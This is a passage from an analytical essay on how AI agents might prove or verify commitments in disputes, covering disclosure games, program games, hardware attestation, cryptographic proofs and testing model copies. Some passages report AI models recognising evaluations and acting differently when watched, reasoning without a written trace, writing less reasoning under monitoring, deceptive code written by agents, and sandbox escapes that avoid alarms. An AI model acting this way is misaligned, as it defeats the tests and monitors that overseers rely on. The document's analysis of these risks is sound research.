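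Clifton sees three obstacles. Making an agent easier to inspect may take time that it can't spare while its rivals are gaining power. AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other. And an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that it can be discovered only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

Even when none of these obstacles applies and the code on display is the code that runs, an agent that can prove anything true about itself still has to want to do so.

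### Why silence can give a bluffer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why an agent might reveal everything even if nobody forces it to. His example is a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller can put any true statement on the label, or leave it blank. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the label is blank, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

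This process is called unravelling, and the economist Paul Milgrom published a related result in the same year. It happens even when the seller has no reputation to protect, since Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyers again. But the seller must be unable to lie, which is a reasonable assumption for apples because buyers can count them later and enforce a guarantee.

Private information about resolve can unravel in the same way. Suppose a fight costs B 0, 10, 20 or 30 dollars, with equal probability, so fighting is worth 50, 40, 30 or 20 dollars to B. A expects to get 30 dollars from a fight, so it will give up at most 70. A mediator awards B the amount halfway between 70 dollars and A's average estimate of what a fight is worth to B. B can prove its true cost for free.

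| What a fight is worth to the Bs still silent | A's average estimate | Award for staying silent | Award the most resolved of them gets by offering proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 30 or 20 | 35 | 52.50 | 60 |
| 40, 30 or 20 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| 30 or 20 | 25 | 47.50 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |

The most resolved B offers proof first, because the award for silence reflects an average that includes less resolved Bs. Once it does, the average for the silent Bs falls, and the next most resolved B has a reason to do the same. By the end only the least resolved B is silent, so A knows exactly how resolved B is.

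The running example has only two kinds of B, so one step is enough. A committed B proves its commitment and gets 60 dollars instead of a fight worth 30. A can then assume that any B without proof is flexible, and offer it 30. If the two kinds are equally likely, the risk of a fight falls from 50 percent to zero, and A's average payoff rises from 50 dollars to 55.

A can infer from B's silence that B is bluffing only if A knows that a committed B could have offered proof. Suppose 80 Bs in 100 are committed. If none of them can prove it, A concedes to everyone, because 80 percent is above the 75 percent threshold for conceding, and nobody fights. Now suppose half of the committed Bs can prove it and do. Of the 60 Bs without proof, 40 are committed, which is only 67 percent, so A should call, and 40 fights follow. These fights are not inevitable, because no B gains by offering proof as long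 as A concedes to everyone. But once A starts calling Bs without proof, every B that has proof must use it.

Proof can also be impractical. In Grossman's example, a doctor has made important discoveries about ulcers but would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain them. When buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a breakdown. If the warranty is complete, the buyer no longer needs to know the quality. A large enough bond has the same effect in the running example.

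### When proof exposes a weakness

An agent that lets others inspect it may reveal more than it wants to. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe a country that could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences.

A numerical example shows how this leads to war. A and B dispute territory worth 100 dollars, and war costs each of them 20. B's army is either weak, with a 40 percent chance of winning, or strong, with an 80 percent chance. War is therefore worth 20 dollars to a weak B and 60 to a strong one. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong. If A offers 60, B accepts either way and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A gets nothing on average. The low offer is worth 60 dollars to A on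 average, so A makes it, and a strong B goes to war.

If there were no weak point, a strong B could admit the inspectors and get 60 dollars without a war. But suppose the weak point is in one of two places. A surprise attack on the right place would gain A 5 dollars and cost B 15, while an attack on the wrong place would cost A 10. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.50 dollars on average, but an inspection would show it the right place. A strong B that admitted the inspectors would therefore finish with 45 dollars, less than the 60 it expects from war, so it refuses. A weak B refuses too, so A learns nothing from the refusal.

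If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, unravelling would work again. DiGiovanni and Clifton think advanced AI agents may face the same difficulty. An agent might be able to prove something about itself only by handing over its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separate parts. For example, the files that prove B will hold out for 60 dollars might also contain the lowest price its owner would accept in another negotiation.

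### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy, in which B reveals its private information only if A is bound to use it in an agreed way. In the example, A could bind itself to leave the weak point alone and offer 65 dollars to a strong B and 25 to a weak one. A strong B would then get 65 dollars instead of 60, and a weak B would get 25 instead of 20. A's average would rise from 60 dollars to 65 because there would be no wars.

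A later version of the paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), proved a general theorem about such arrangements. Each player submits a commitment device that can respond to the other players' devices. The device determines what the player will do and who will receive the player's private information. In the equilibrium they construct, each device discloses everything and follows an agreed plan if all the other devices are the expected ones. If one player submits a different device, the other players' devices disclose nothing to that player and punish it.

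Under the theorem, the payoffs that the players can reach in equilibrium are exactly those that meet two conditions. First, some joint plan must produce them, possibly using a shared random signal. Second, every type of every player must expect at least as much as it could get if the others did their worst to it without revealing their own types. If the worst that A and B can do to each other in the 100-dollar dispute is fight, they can reach every peaceful division that gives each at least 30 dollars.

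An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges covered players who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their private information. The payoffs must then also be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would do better by pretending to be another. This requirement is why no procedure could guarantee peace in the earlier example of strong and weak sides, where a fight cost each side 10 dollars and keeping the peace would have taken 110 dollars.

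Conditional disclosure removes this limit because a weak side that wants to be treated as strong cannot prove that it is. Equally matched sides can split the 100 dollars evenly, and a strong side can take 80 from a weak one. On average, a strong side gets 65 dollars and a weak side 35, compared with 55 and 25 from fighting. No settlement requires more than 100 dollars.

Conditions can matter even if there is no weakness to exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two firms in an auction where both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm privately knows how much it values the prize, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium both firms keep their values secret, and a firm with a value of 0.8 expects a profit of 0.32. With conditional disclosure, they could agree that the firm with the higher value will win with a tiny bid, and the same firm would expect almost 0.64.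 (The extra profit comes at the expense of whoever collects the bids.)

The theorem requires each player to be bound to punish, even if punishing leaves it worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton's settlement for the two countries gives B a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 80 dollars if it is strong and 40 if it is weak. With the numbers above, A would average 50 dollars, less than the 60 it gets by making its low offer and risking war. The settlement is still an equilibrium, because B's device would fight if A submitted anything else, and A would then average only 30. A accepts the settlement because of a threat like the committed B's, except that A can read this one in advance.

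### Programs that read programs

Research on program games shows several ways for two devices to respond to each other without circularity. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action.

Most of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so without programs both end up with 0.

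In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2 points. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. But even a harmless difference, such as a renamed variable, makes the programs defect.

Other programs, such as DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), look for a proof of what their opponent will do. DupocBot searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one shows that the other program will cooperate with it. It can't be exploited, since that would require a proof that the other program will cooperate when it won't. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe an apparent difficulty when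 DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each copy seems to need the other to go first.

The two copies cooperate if they search long enough proofs, as Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It implies that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. "Both copies cooperate" is such a statement, because if a short enough proof of it exists, both copies will find the proof and cooperate.

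A program's default action when it finds no proof can matter a great deal. CupodBot's default is the opposite of DupocBot's, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other, so they must choose opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects, and CupodBot loses a point. In the running example, A's default depends on whether its estimate is above or below the 75 percent threshold.

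Programs can also simulate each other. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it. The chance of unconditional cooperation guarantees that the chain of simulations eventually ends. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this idea to players with private information. A player can gain slightly by submitting a different program, because the others sometimes cooperate unconditionally. If they do so with a probability of 1 percent, the gain is at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game. The method also requires that a program can't tell whether it is running in a simulation, because otherwise it could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

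A further problem with sharing source code is that a rival could read the private information in it before committing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code in full, but report only the actions and disclosures that the commitment devices call for. If a copy tried to send anything that the other agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

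### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Until recently, programs were poor at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models had more difficulty with strategies that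 use randomness.

If A could tell committed Bs from flexible ones with 88 percent accuracy, it would avoid most of the fights in the running example when half of Bs are committed. A B that looked committed would be 88 percent likely to be so, and A would concede. Fights would happen only when A mistook a committed B for a flexible one, which is 6 percent of the time instead of 50. But if only a quarter of Bs were committed, one that looked committed would be just 71 percent likely to be so, and A would call anyway. Judging whether an agent will carry out a threat may also be harder than predicting ten moves of a short program.

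Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two. Each match had ten stages. Before every stage after the first, the model could read its opponent's most recent program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped.

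The deceptive agents often wrote code to exploit their opponents, and sometimes code that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader, but they did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma populations of all-honest and all-deceptive agents were each stable. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Instead, the model studied its opponent between stages and adapted its next program in response. Its programs became simpler over time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mostly more complex in the Coin Game.

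Glass had players submit strategies in plain English instead of code. One player reads the other's strategy and either shares a sum of money equally or keeps it all, and the two later swap roles. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and decided what each strategy implied. Of the nine strategies, sharing with anyone who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1 points, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for never sharing. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of Claude's 81 decisions.

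When two players with the winning strategy meet, what they have written is equally consistent with sharing and keeping. Claude chose sharing. Glass attributes that choice to the model that interprets the strategies, not to the strategies. Players with a more suspicious interpreter could submit the same strategies and receive nothing from each other.

### Seeing only part of the program

Real agents may know only how a rival behaves in tests, or which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this as partial transparency. Each program receives a probability for each program it might be facing, instead of the other program's code. It cooperates if the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with add up to at least a certain threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's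 identity that this information removes.

In their experiments with eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while with caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency. The running example changes abruptly at 75 percent for a similar reason, since A's yes-or-no choice switches when its confidence passes a fixed level.

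These thresholds depend partly on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. When Duclaux and colleagues made the opposite assumption about that problem, programs still cooperated fully when transparency was high, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Information about a program is useful only if it helps predict what the program will do. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the players then gain nothing from reading each other's programs, and that if they don't randomise, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game. For example, if a rival sees only how a program responds to a set of tests, a player can change what it does in every other situation. In the running example, A could examine thousands of lines of B's code and still be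 at even odds if B's owner could swap in a flexible B that matched every line A had seen.

### When the program makes a threat

Most of these results come from games about cooperation, where a program that always defects is easy to deal with. Another program that recognises it does best by defecting too, which earns 0 points instead of −1 and also punishes the stubborn program.

A committed B is a different kind of stubborn program, one that demands 60 dollars and fights if A refuses. A's best reply is to give in, since it prefers 40 dollars to a fight worth 30. The poor results of unconditional strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Glass's tournament are therefore not evidence that readable threats would fail. This doesn't settle whether more agents would then make such threats.

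The ability to read code carries over from one setting to the other. A version of DupocBot for this dispute would call unless it found a proof that B would fight. It would concede to every committed B and call every flexible one, so it would never mistake a real commitment for a bluff.

Reading does not help if the two programs are bound to incompatible demands. The theorem on conditional disclosure allows any division of the 100 dollars that gives each side at least 30, but doesn't determine which one the players will choose. Suppose A's developers write a program that accepts an even split and fights over anything worse, while B's developers write one that insists on 60. The programs will fight even though each can read the other perfectly. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that developers who work separately may choose different settlements, or produce agents that cannot understand each other's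 commitments.

Clifton argues that no amount of transparency removes this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit themselves before they know what others have committed to. Fallback rules could reduce the damage. Two agents could each commit to a first demand, a second procedure if their demands clash, and a third if the second fails. In the example, both programs could include a rule to toss a coin to decide whether B gets 50 or 60 dollars. B would average 55 dollars and A 45, instead of 30 each from a fight. The rule works only if both programs contain it, so the developers would have to agree on the coin toss even if they couldn't agree on the split.

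## Whether a commitment in code or weights can be checked

Programs can only read each other usefully if the code on display is the code that runs, and if a reader can work out what it will do. Both may be true of a program a few lines long. But an AI agent in 2026 is usually a neural network with billions of numerical weights, running on a computer that its owner controls. In the running example, A would need to establish four facts about such a B:

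- The system that B shows to A is the one that is negotiating.
- That system would fight if A offered 30 dollars.
- Neither the system nor its owner can undo this before the dispute ends.
- The system's output controls whether there is a fight.

If any of these is false, B may back down. A should concede only if it is at least 75 percent confident that B will fight. If the four facts are independent, A has to be about 93 percent sure of each, because 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. If A is only 70 percent sure that the owner can't intervene, it should not concede even if it understands the weights perfectly.

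### Which system is running

The easiest tool to use is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If B publishes the fingerprint of its weights before the negotiation and hands over the file later, A can check that B did not swap the file in between.

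Cryptographers call such a published value a commitment, although it commits B to a particular file, not to fighting. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) say that the value must be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the weights from it, and binding, so that B cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

A also needs to know that B's machine is using that file. Some processors can seal off part of a computer so that even its operator can't read or alter what happens inside. In a process called attestation, the processor then signs a record of the software it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware fingerprints the weights once, at startup, and signs the fingerprint together with a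 one-time number so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The hardware can then certify that this model produced this output from these inputs.

Running a model inside sealed hardware now slows it only slightly. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced the rate at which a model processed text by 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of only 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200 chips, although a badly configured system lost 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

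That protection is weaker against someone who can open up the machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers with physical access forged an attestation in 2025 that passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks. In a dispute, B's owner usually has access to the machine and has the most to gain from a forgery. Moving the machine to A's premises would give A a chance to steal what is inside, so the two sides may need a neutral site.

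Even at a neutral site, A has to trust the manufacturer and whoever checks the signatures. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that attestation shifts where trust is needed without removing the need for it. That may be acceptable to two companies, but less so to two governments if one has influence over the manufacturer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attesting AI workloads reliably enough for regulation or a treaty still requires research and development.

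B could avoid relying on hardware by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could use one to show that the model behind its published fingerprint gave a certain reply to a certain message, while keeping the weights secret. This would suit an agent whose weights also contain information it wants to protect.

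Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full cryptographic proofs typically multiply the computation needed to run a model by 1,000 or more. One system takes about 15 minutes to prove that a language model with up to 13 billion weights ran correctly, and leading models are much larger. That is too slow for proving every reply of an ordinary chatbot. But an agent in a dispute that could lead to war might need to prove only a few decisive replies, and could accept a 15-minute delay for each.

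Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster check. The machine fixes a record of every internal value that the network computed to reach its answer. The verifier picks a value in the last layer at random, recalculates it from the values that fed into it, then does the same for one of those values, and so on back to the input. If the machine ran a very different model, its record will not match the published weights. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and in the experiments the check always caught a model that behaved very differently from the expected one.

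A bluffing B, though, could be identical to a committed B except in what it does when A offers 30 dollars, and the fast check is not designed to catch such a small difference. The check also exposes some of the model's internal values. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes another low-overhead method, which stores 258 bytes of internal values for every 32 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) that the model processes. But a trusted third party then has to run the model again to check them.

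### What the system would do

Once A knows which weights are running, it still has to work out what they will do. A reader can find the line that decides whether to cooperate in the programs from the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, but a neural network has no such line. Each of its units multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. Each step is easy to follow, but a large model performs billions for each word. If the network has a policy of holding out for 60 dollars, that policy depends on a great many weights that also affect its other behavior.

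*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about how AI systems might bind themselves, concludes that large networks might remain unreadable even to a much more capable inspector. It compares them with animal brains. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but after years of work they still understand little of how its brain functions. No human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its neural connections.

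A reader of the essay objected that biologists know which of the worm's neurons are connected but not how strong the connections are. An inspector can have both kinds of information about an AI model, and can therefore run it. This is an advantage, but running a model shows only how it responds to the inputs the inspector tries.

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation, because the ones described above cover one computation at a time. B could prove that its model refuses when it receives the message "I offer you 30 dollars". But A might change the input by rewording the offer, adding an argument or waiting a week, and would need a proof that covered all of these variations.

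Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal states represent, and some developers already use their methods in audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, checks whether a model thinks it is being tested. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the transcript of a test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this belief to a specific choice the model made.

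A could look for an intention to back down in much the same way, but the result would be a judgement about particular transcripts, which wouldn't guarantee what the model will do next. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. A would need to know the direction above all, because the same awareness could make one agent firmer and another more willing to settle.

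A model may also have hidden behaviour that inspection does not find.

The essay on commitment suggests that agents might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read if being trusted brought them enough profitable deals. Early AI systems would then be poor at proving their commitments, and later ones would be better. Dividing an agent into separate modules might help, but according to the essay, one part of a capable agent probably can't be understood in isolation from the rest. One commenter was more optimistic, thinking that an advanced AI might find it easier to scrutinise another network than to hide its intentions in its own. The value of inspection depends heavily on whether scrutiny or concealment turns out to be easier.

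If A can't verify B's commitment, a third party might be able to. In the essay's most ambitious version, several agents jointly build a much more powerful system whose only task is to verify commitments. Since they all watch its construction, no single agent can easily bias it. B also wouldn't have to show A its weights. But the system would have to keep improving as the agents did, and the deals it made possible would have to be worth more than it cost to run.

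An easier possibility is to use existing trust. A third agent, C, can vouch for B if A trusts C because A and C share many components, and C trusts B because of their long history. The essay presents this as a rough sketch because it works only where such links already exist.

### Testing a copy

A can also test a copy of B by offering it 30 dollars in a simulated dispute. This is more informative than any test of a human negotiator, because A can repeat it with new copies from exactly the same starting point. If 100 copies all hold out, A can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 would back down under the same conditions. However, the model may not treat a simulated dispute the same way as a real one.

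Leading models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines some models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily act differently. Anthropic's figure, which cheema quotes, is closer to what A needs to know. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for the same model, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Suspicion would do less harm if the model were just as suspicious in real negotiations, because it would then have no reason to treat tests differently.

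A's test could err in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a model under test may seem more cooperative or trustworthy than it would in use, particularly if it infers that only safe-looking models get released. A committed B that mistook A's test for a safety test might therefore accept 30 dollars. A would conclude that B was flexible, call in the real dispute and end up in a fight.

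A bluffer that realises A is testing its resolve has the opposite incentive. It should refuse 30 dollars in every simulation and accept it in the real dispute. If it can reliably recognise a simulation, its refusals there are no more informative than cheap talk, because it loses nothing by refusing an imaginary offer.

A test can also fail because B knows the questions in advance. Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a company proves cryptographically that its model has passed an audit. They showed that a company that knew the audit data beforehand could produce a model that was over 99 percent accurate in the audit but less than 30 percent accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked, but the proof covered only the model's performance in the audit. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

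Their remedy is to use fresh test data, independent of the model and its training. In the running example, A would choose its test scenarios only after B had published the fingerprint of its weights, and A would have to avoid reusing them. This stops B from preparing for particular scenarios, but the model may still recognise the general style of a test.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and A can examine this too, but the evidence it provides may be getting weaker. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Deciding to drop a bluff probably takes less thought than solving such problems, so the decision might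 leave no written trace. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

Both sides take a risk when A runs a copy of B. B exposes any secrets the copy contains, and A lets a rival's agent onto its own computers. DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box is meant to contain the copies, but AISI's results suggest that a weak box would not be enough. In the least protected of its simulated environments, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for this test, and the model still refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. The monitor also checked only the model's actions, and it caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

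### Whether anyone can undo the commitment

Suppose A is satisfied that the model it is negotiating with would fight. B's owner could still install an update, restore a version saved before the commitment, or hand the negotiation to someone else. A hardware signature from the morning doesn't show which model is running in the afternoon. A could ask for a new signature before every message, but B's owner could still make any of these changes after the last one.

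Hardware can block some of these moves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes additions to sealed environments that provide a trustworthy clock, prevent a return to an earlier state, and prevent secret copying. They add about 750 lines of code that users have to trust. An update interrupts the service for 10 milliseconds, and moving up to 16 kilobytes of stored data to another machine takes 0.7 seconds. A model's weights are far larger than 16 kilobytes, but a record that B may not accept less than 60 dollars before a certain date would fit.

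A commitment to refuse is easier to make irrevocable than a commitment to attack, because the owner may still be able to switch the machine off. B can't launch an attack without power. But if B's threat is to withhold its agreement, and nobody else has the authority to sign, switching it off still doesn't produce a deal. Schelling's house buyer benefited from the same arrangement when the board of directors could not meet for several months.

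Other copies of the model are a further problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that supervising how a country uses an AI model requires monitoring every running instance of it. It suggests keeping the weights at a few secure sites, but protecting them against the most capable states could take many years. A's task is somewhat easier if only one instance can sign a settlement, because the willingness of other instances to back down doesn't matter, but A then has to verify who has the authority to sign.

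### From the output to the action

A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation illustrates the last of the four facts with two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each robot can read the other's program. But if nobody has checked that the program controls the robot's arm, a robot could display a program that cooperates and then press the button to defect. The agenda calls this a "credibility gap". In the running example, B's model might order a fight and its owner's staff might ignore the order.

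*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that checking an AI agent in business requires verifying its tools, permissions and restrictions as well as the hardware it runs on. Such checks are practical for some digital actions. For example, if a bank account requires a digital signature and only the sealed model holds the key, A can be fairly sure that no one else will move the money.

Military action is much harder to verify. A missile launch may depend on cables, computers and officers as well as the model's output, and B's owner could interrupt the process at any of them. B could also give A full access to its weights after secretly changing something else. If B had disconnected the launch system a month earlier, for example, every test of the weights would correctly show that its model was committed, but B could not carry out the threat. The essay on commitment mentions this weakness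 of inspection in general terms.

B might also have set up a separate system to retaliate automatically. A could then inspect B's model, find it flexible, and wrongly conclude that it was safe to call B's bluff.

### Putting the commitment in a separate device

B could put its commitment in a small device that anyone can understand, instead of making a large model readable. One example is a smart contract, a short program on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain) that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Anyone can read the code, and its creator can't change it afterwards unless the code allows this.

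B could lock 30 dollars in a smart contract that destroys the money if B settles for less than 60. This is the 30-dollar bond from the earlier example, but without a third party whom B could persuade to release it. A then no longer needs to understand B's weights.

A smart contract can respond only to payments it can detect. Suppose A pays 60 dollars through the contract, and B secretly returns 30. The contract records a settlement of 60 dollars, so B keeps its bond. B's owner could also compensate B for a lost bond. A smart contract works best when it already controls all the money at stake and neither side can pay the other outside it.

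In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated agreements of this type in a board game. Two players crossed a board of coloured squares, and each step used up one chip of the square's colour. Each player held mostly chips of one colour, so they often needed each other's help. In one version, a player could promise to use its own chips for some of the other's later steps but was free to break the promise.

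In another version, the players first discussed who would pay for which squares. A separate language model turned their agreement into a short machine-readable list, which took effect only if both players approved it. The game then made the payments automatically. In a third version, the whole conversation was the contract, and a language model read it each turn to decide whether it covered a move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the models negotiate themselves can lead to better joint results than ordinary trading.

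The automatic list is a good example of a readable commitment, because a player who relies on it doesn't have to predict what the other model will choose later. But the game can transfer only chips that the player who owes them still has, and a player who had too few got a score of zero. These contracts were also promises, and both sides had approved them. A threat needs no approval from its target, but a device that can carry it out must control something the target cares about.

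Automatic retaliation systems are the military counterpart. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* refers to Soviet nuclear control systems from the Cold War that sensors could presumably trigger with very little human involvement. According to the essay, simple devices are well suited to threats of destruction, which need only a trigger and a response, but much less suited to a complex trade agreement with many exceptions.

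The Soviet system also shows that a device must be visible as well as simple. According to the essay, Soviet policy was to tell outsiders little about the system, which wasted much of its value as a deterrent. But inspectors who confirmed that the sensors were connected to the missiles could also learn how to disconnect them.

Simple devices can also misfire. The essay notes that nuclear deterrence has led to mistaken near-launches because of unforeseen details such as unusual weather. In the running example, suppose A knows that B's device will start a fight if A refuses to pay 60 dollars, but will also start one by mistake 5 percent of the time when A agrees to pay. Conceding is then worth an average of 39.50 dollars to A, still more than the 30 dollars A gets from the fight that follows a refusal. A therefore concedes, and 5 percent of disputes end in a fight that neither side intended.

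### How accurate inspection has to be

Imperfect inspection can prevent most fights. Suppose A combines the available methods into a single pass-fail test of B. The test passes 90 percent of committed Bs and 20 percent of bluffers, and the two kinds are equally common, so z is 0.5.

Out of 200 Bs, 90 committed ones and 20 bluffers pass the check. If B passes, it is therefore 82 percent likely to be committed, so A concedes. Only 10 of the 90 Bs that fail are committed, so A calls. A fights only those 10, and the risk of breakdown falls from 50 percent to 5 percent.

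Most of the benefit goes to B. A committed B now averages 57 dollars instead of 30, and a bluffer averages 36 instead of 30. A's average rises only from 50 dollars to 51.50, even though the test prevents nine fights out of ten. A would have little reason to pay for the test, so B's side would probably have to.

The result also depends on bluffers not getting much better at passing the check. If 30 percent of them pass, a B that passes is 75 percent likely to be committed, and A is indifferent between conceding and calling. Above 30 percent, A does better to call every B, including those that pass, so committed Bs end up in fights again and the risk of breakdown returns to 50 percent. Each bluffer has a reason to improve its chances as long as a pass is worth 60 dollars, even though a pass becomes worthless if too many succeed.

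When commitment is rarer, the test has to be much better at catching bluffers. The table assumes that 90 percent of committed Bs pass:

| Probability that B is committed before the test (z) | Highest pass rate for bluffers at which A still concedes after a pass | Risk of a fight without the test | Risk if bluffers stay below that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.3% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
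| 0.50 | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 7% |

The original test, which passes 20 percent of bluffers, is therefore useless when only a quarter of Bs are committed.

When commitment is common, testing can even cause fights, as happened earlier when only some committed Bs could offer proof. If 80 Bs in 100 are committed, 8 committed Bs and 16 bluffers fail the original test. A calls all 24, which leads to 8 fights, whereas there would have been none without the test.

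A can make a pass more convincing by requiring two tests. Suppose z is 0.5 again, but bluffers have learned to pass 40 percent of the time, so a single pass no longer persuades A to concede. If the two results are independent, 81 percent of committed Bs pass both tests, but only 16 percent of bluffers do. A B that passes both is 84 percent likely to be committed, so A concedes. More committed Bs now fail at least one test, so the risk of a fight is 9.5 percent, compared with 5 percent when one pass was enough to persuade A, but this is still far below the 50 percent risk if A never concedes.

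Two tests are unlikely to be independent if they use the same method. A bluffer that passes one simulated dispute because it recognises simulations will probably pass the next one for the same reason. If every bluffer that passes the first test also passes the second, 40 percent of bluffers still pass both, and A goes back to calling everyone. A second test is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as internal readings of the model instead of another simulation.

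## How better inspection changes the incentive to commit

In the examples so far, a fixed share of Bs were committed, and A had to work out which ones. In practice, whoever builds or instructs an agent chooses whether to bind it, and that choice depends on what rivals will be able to see.

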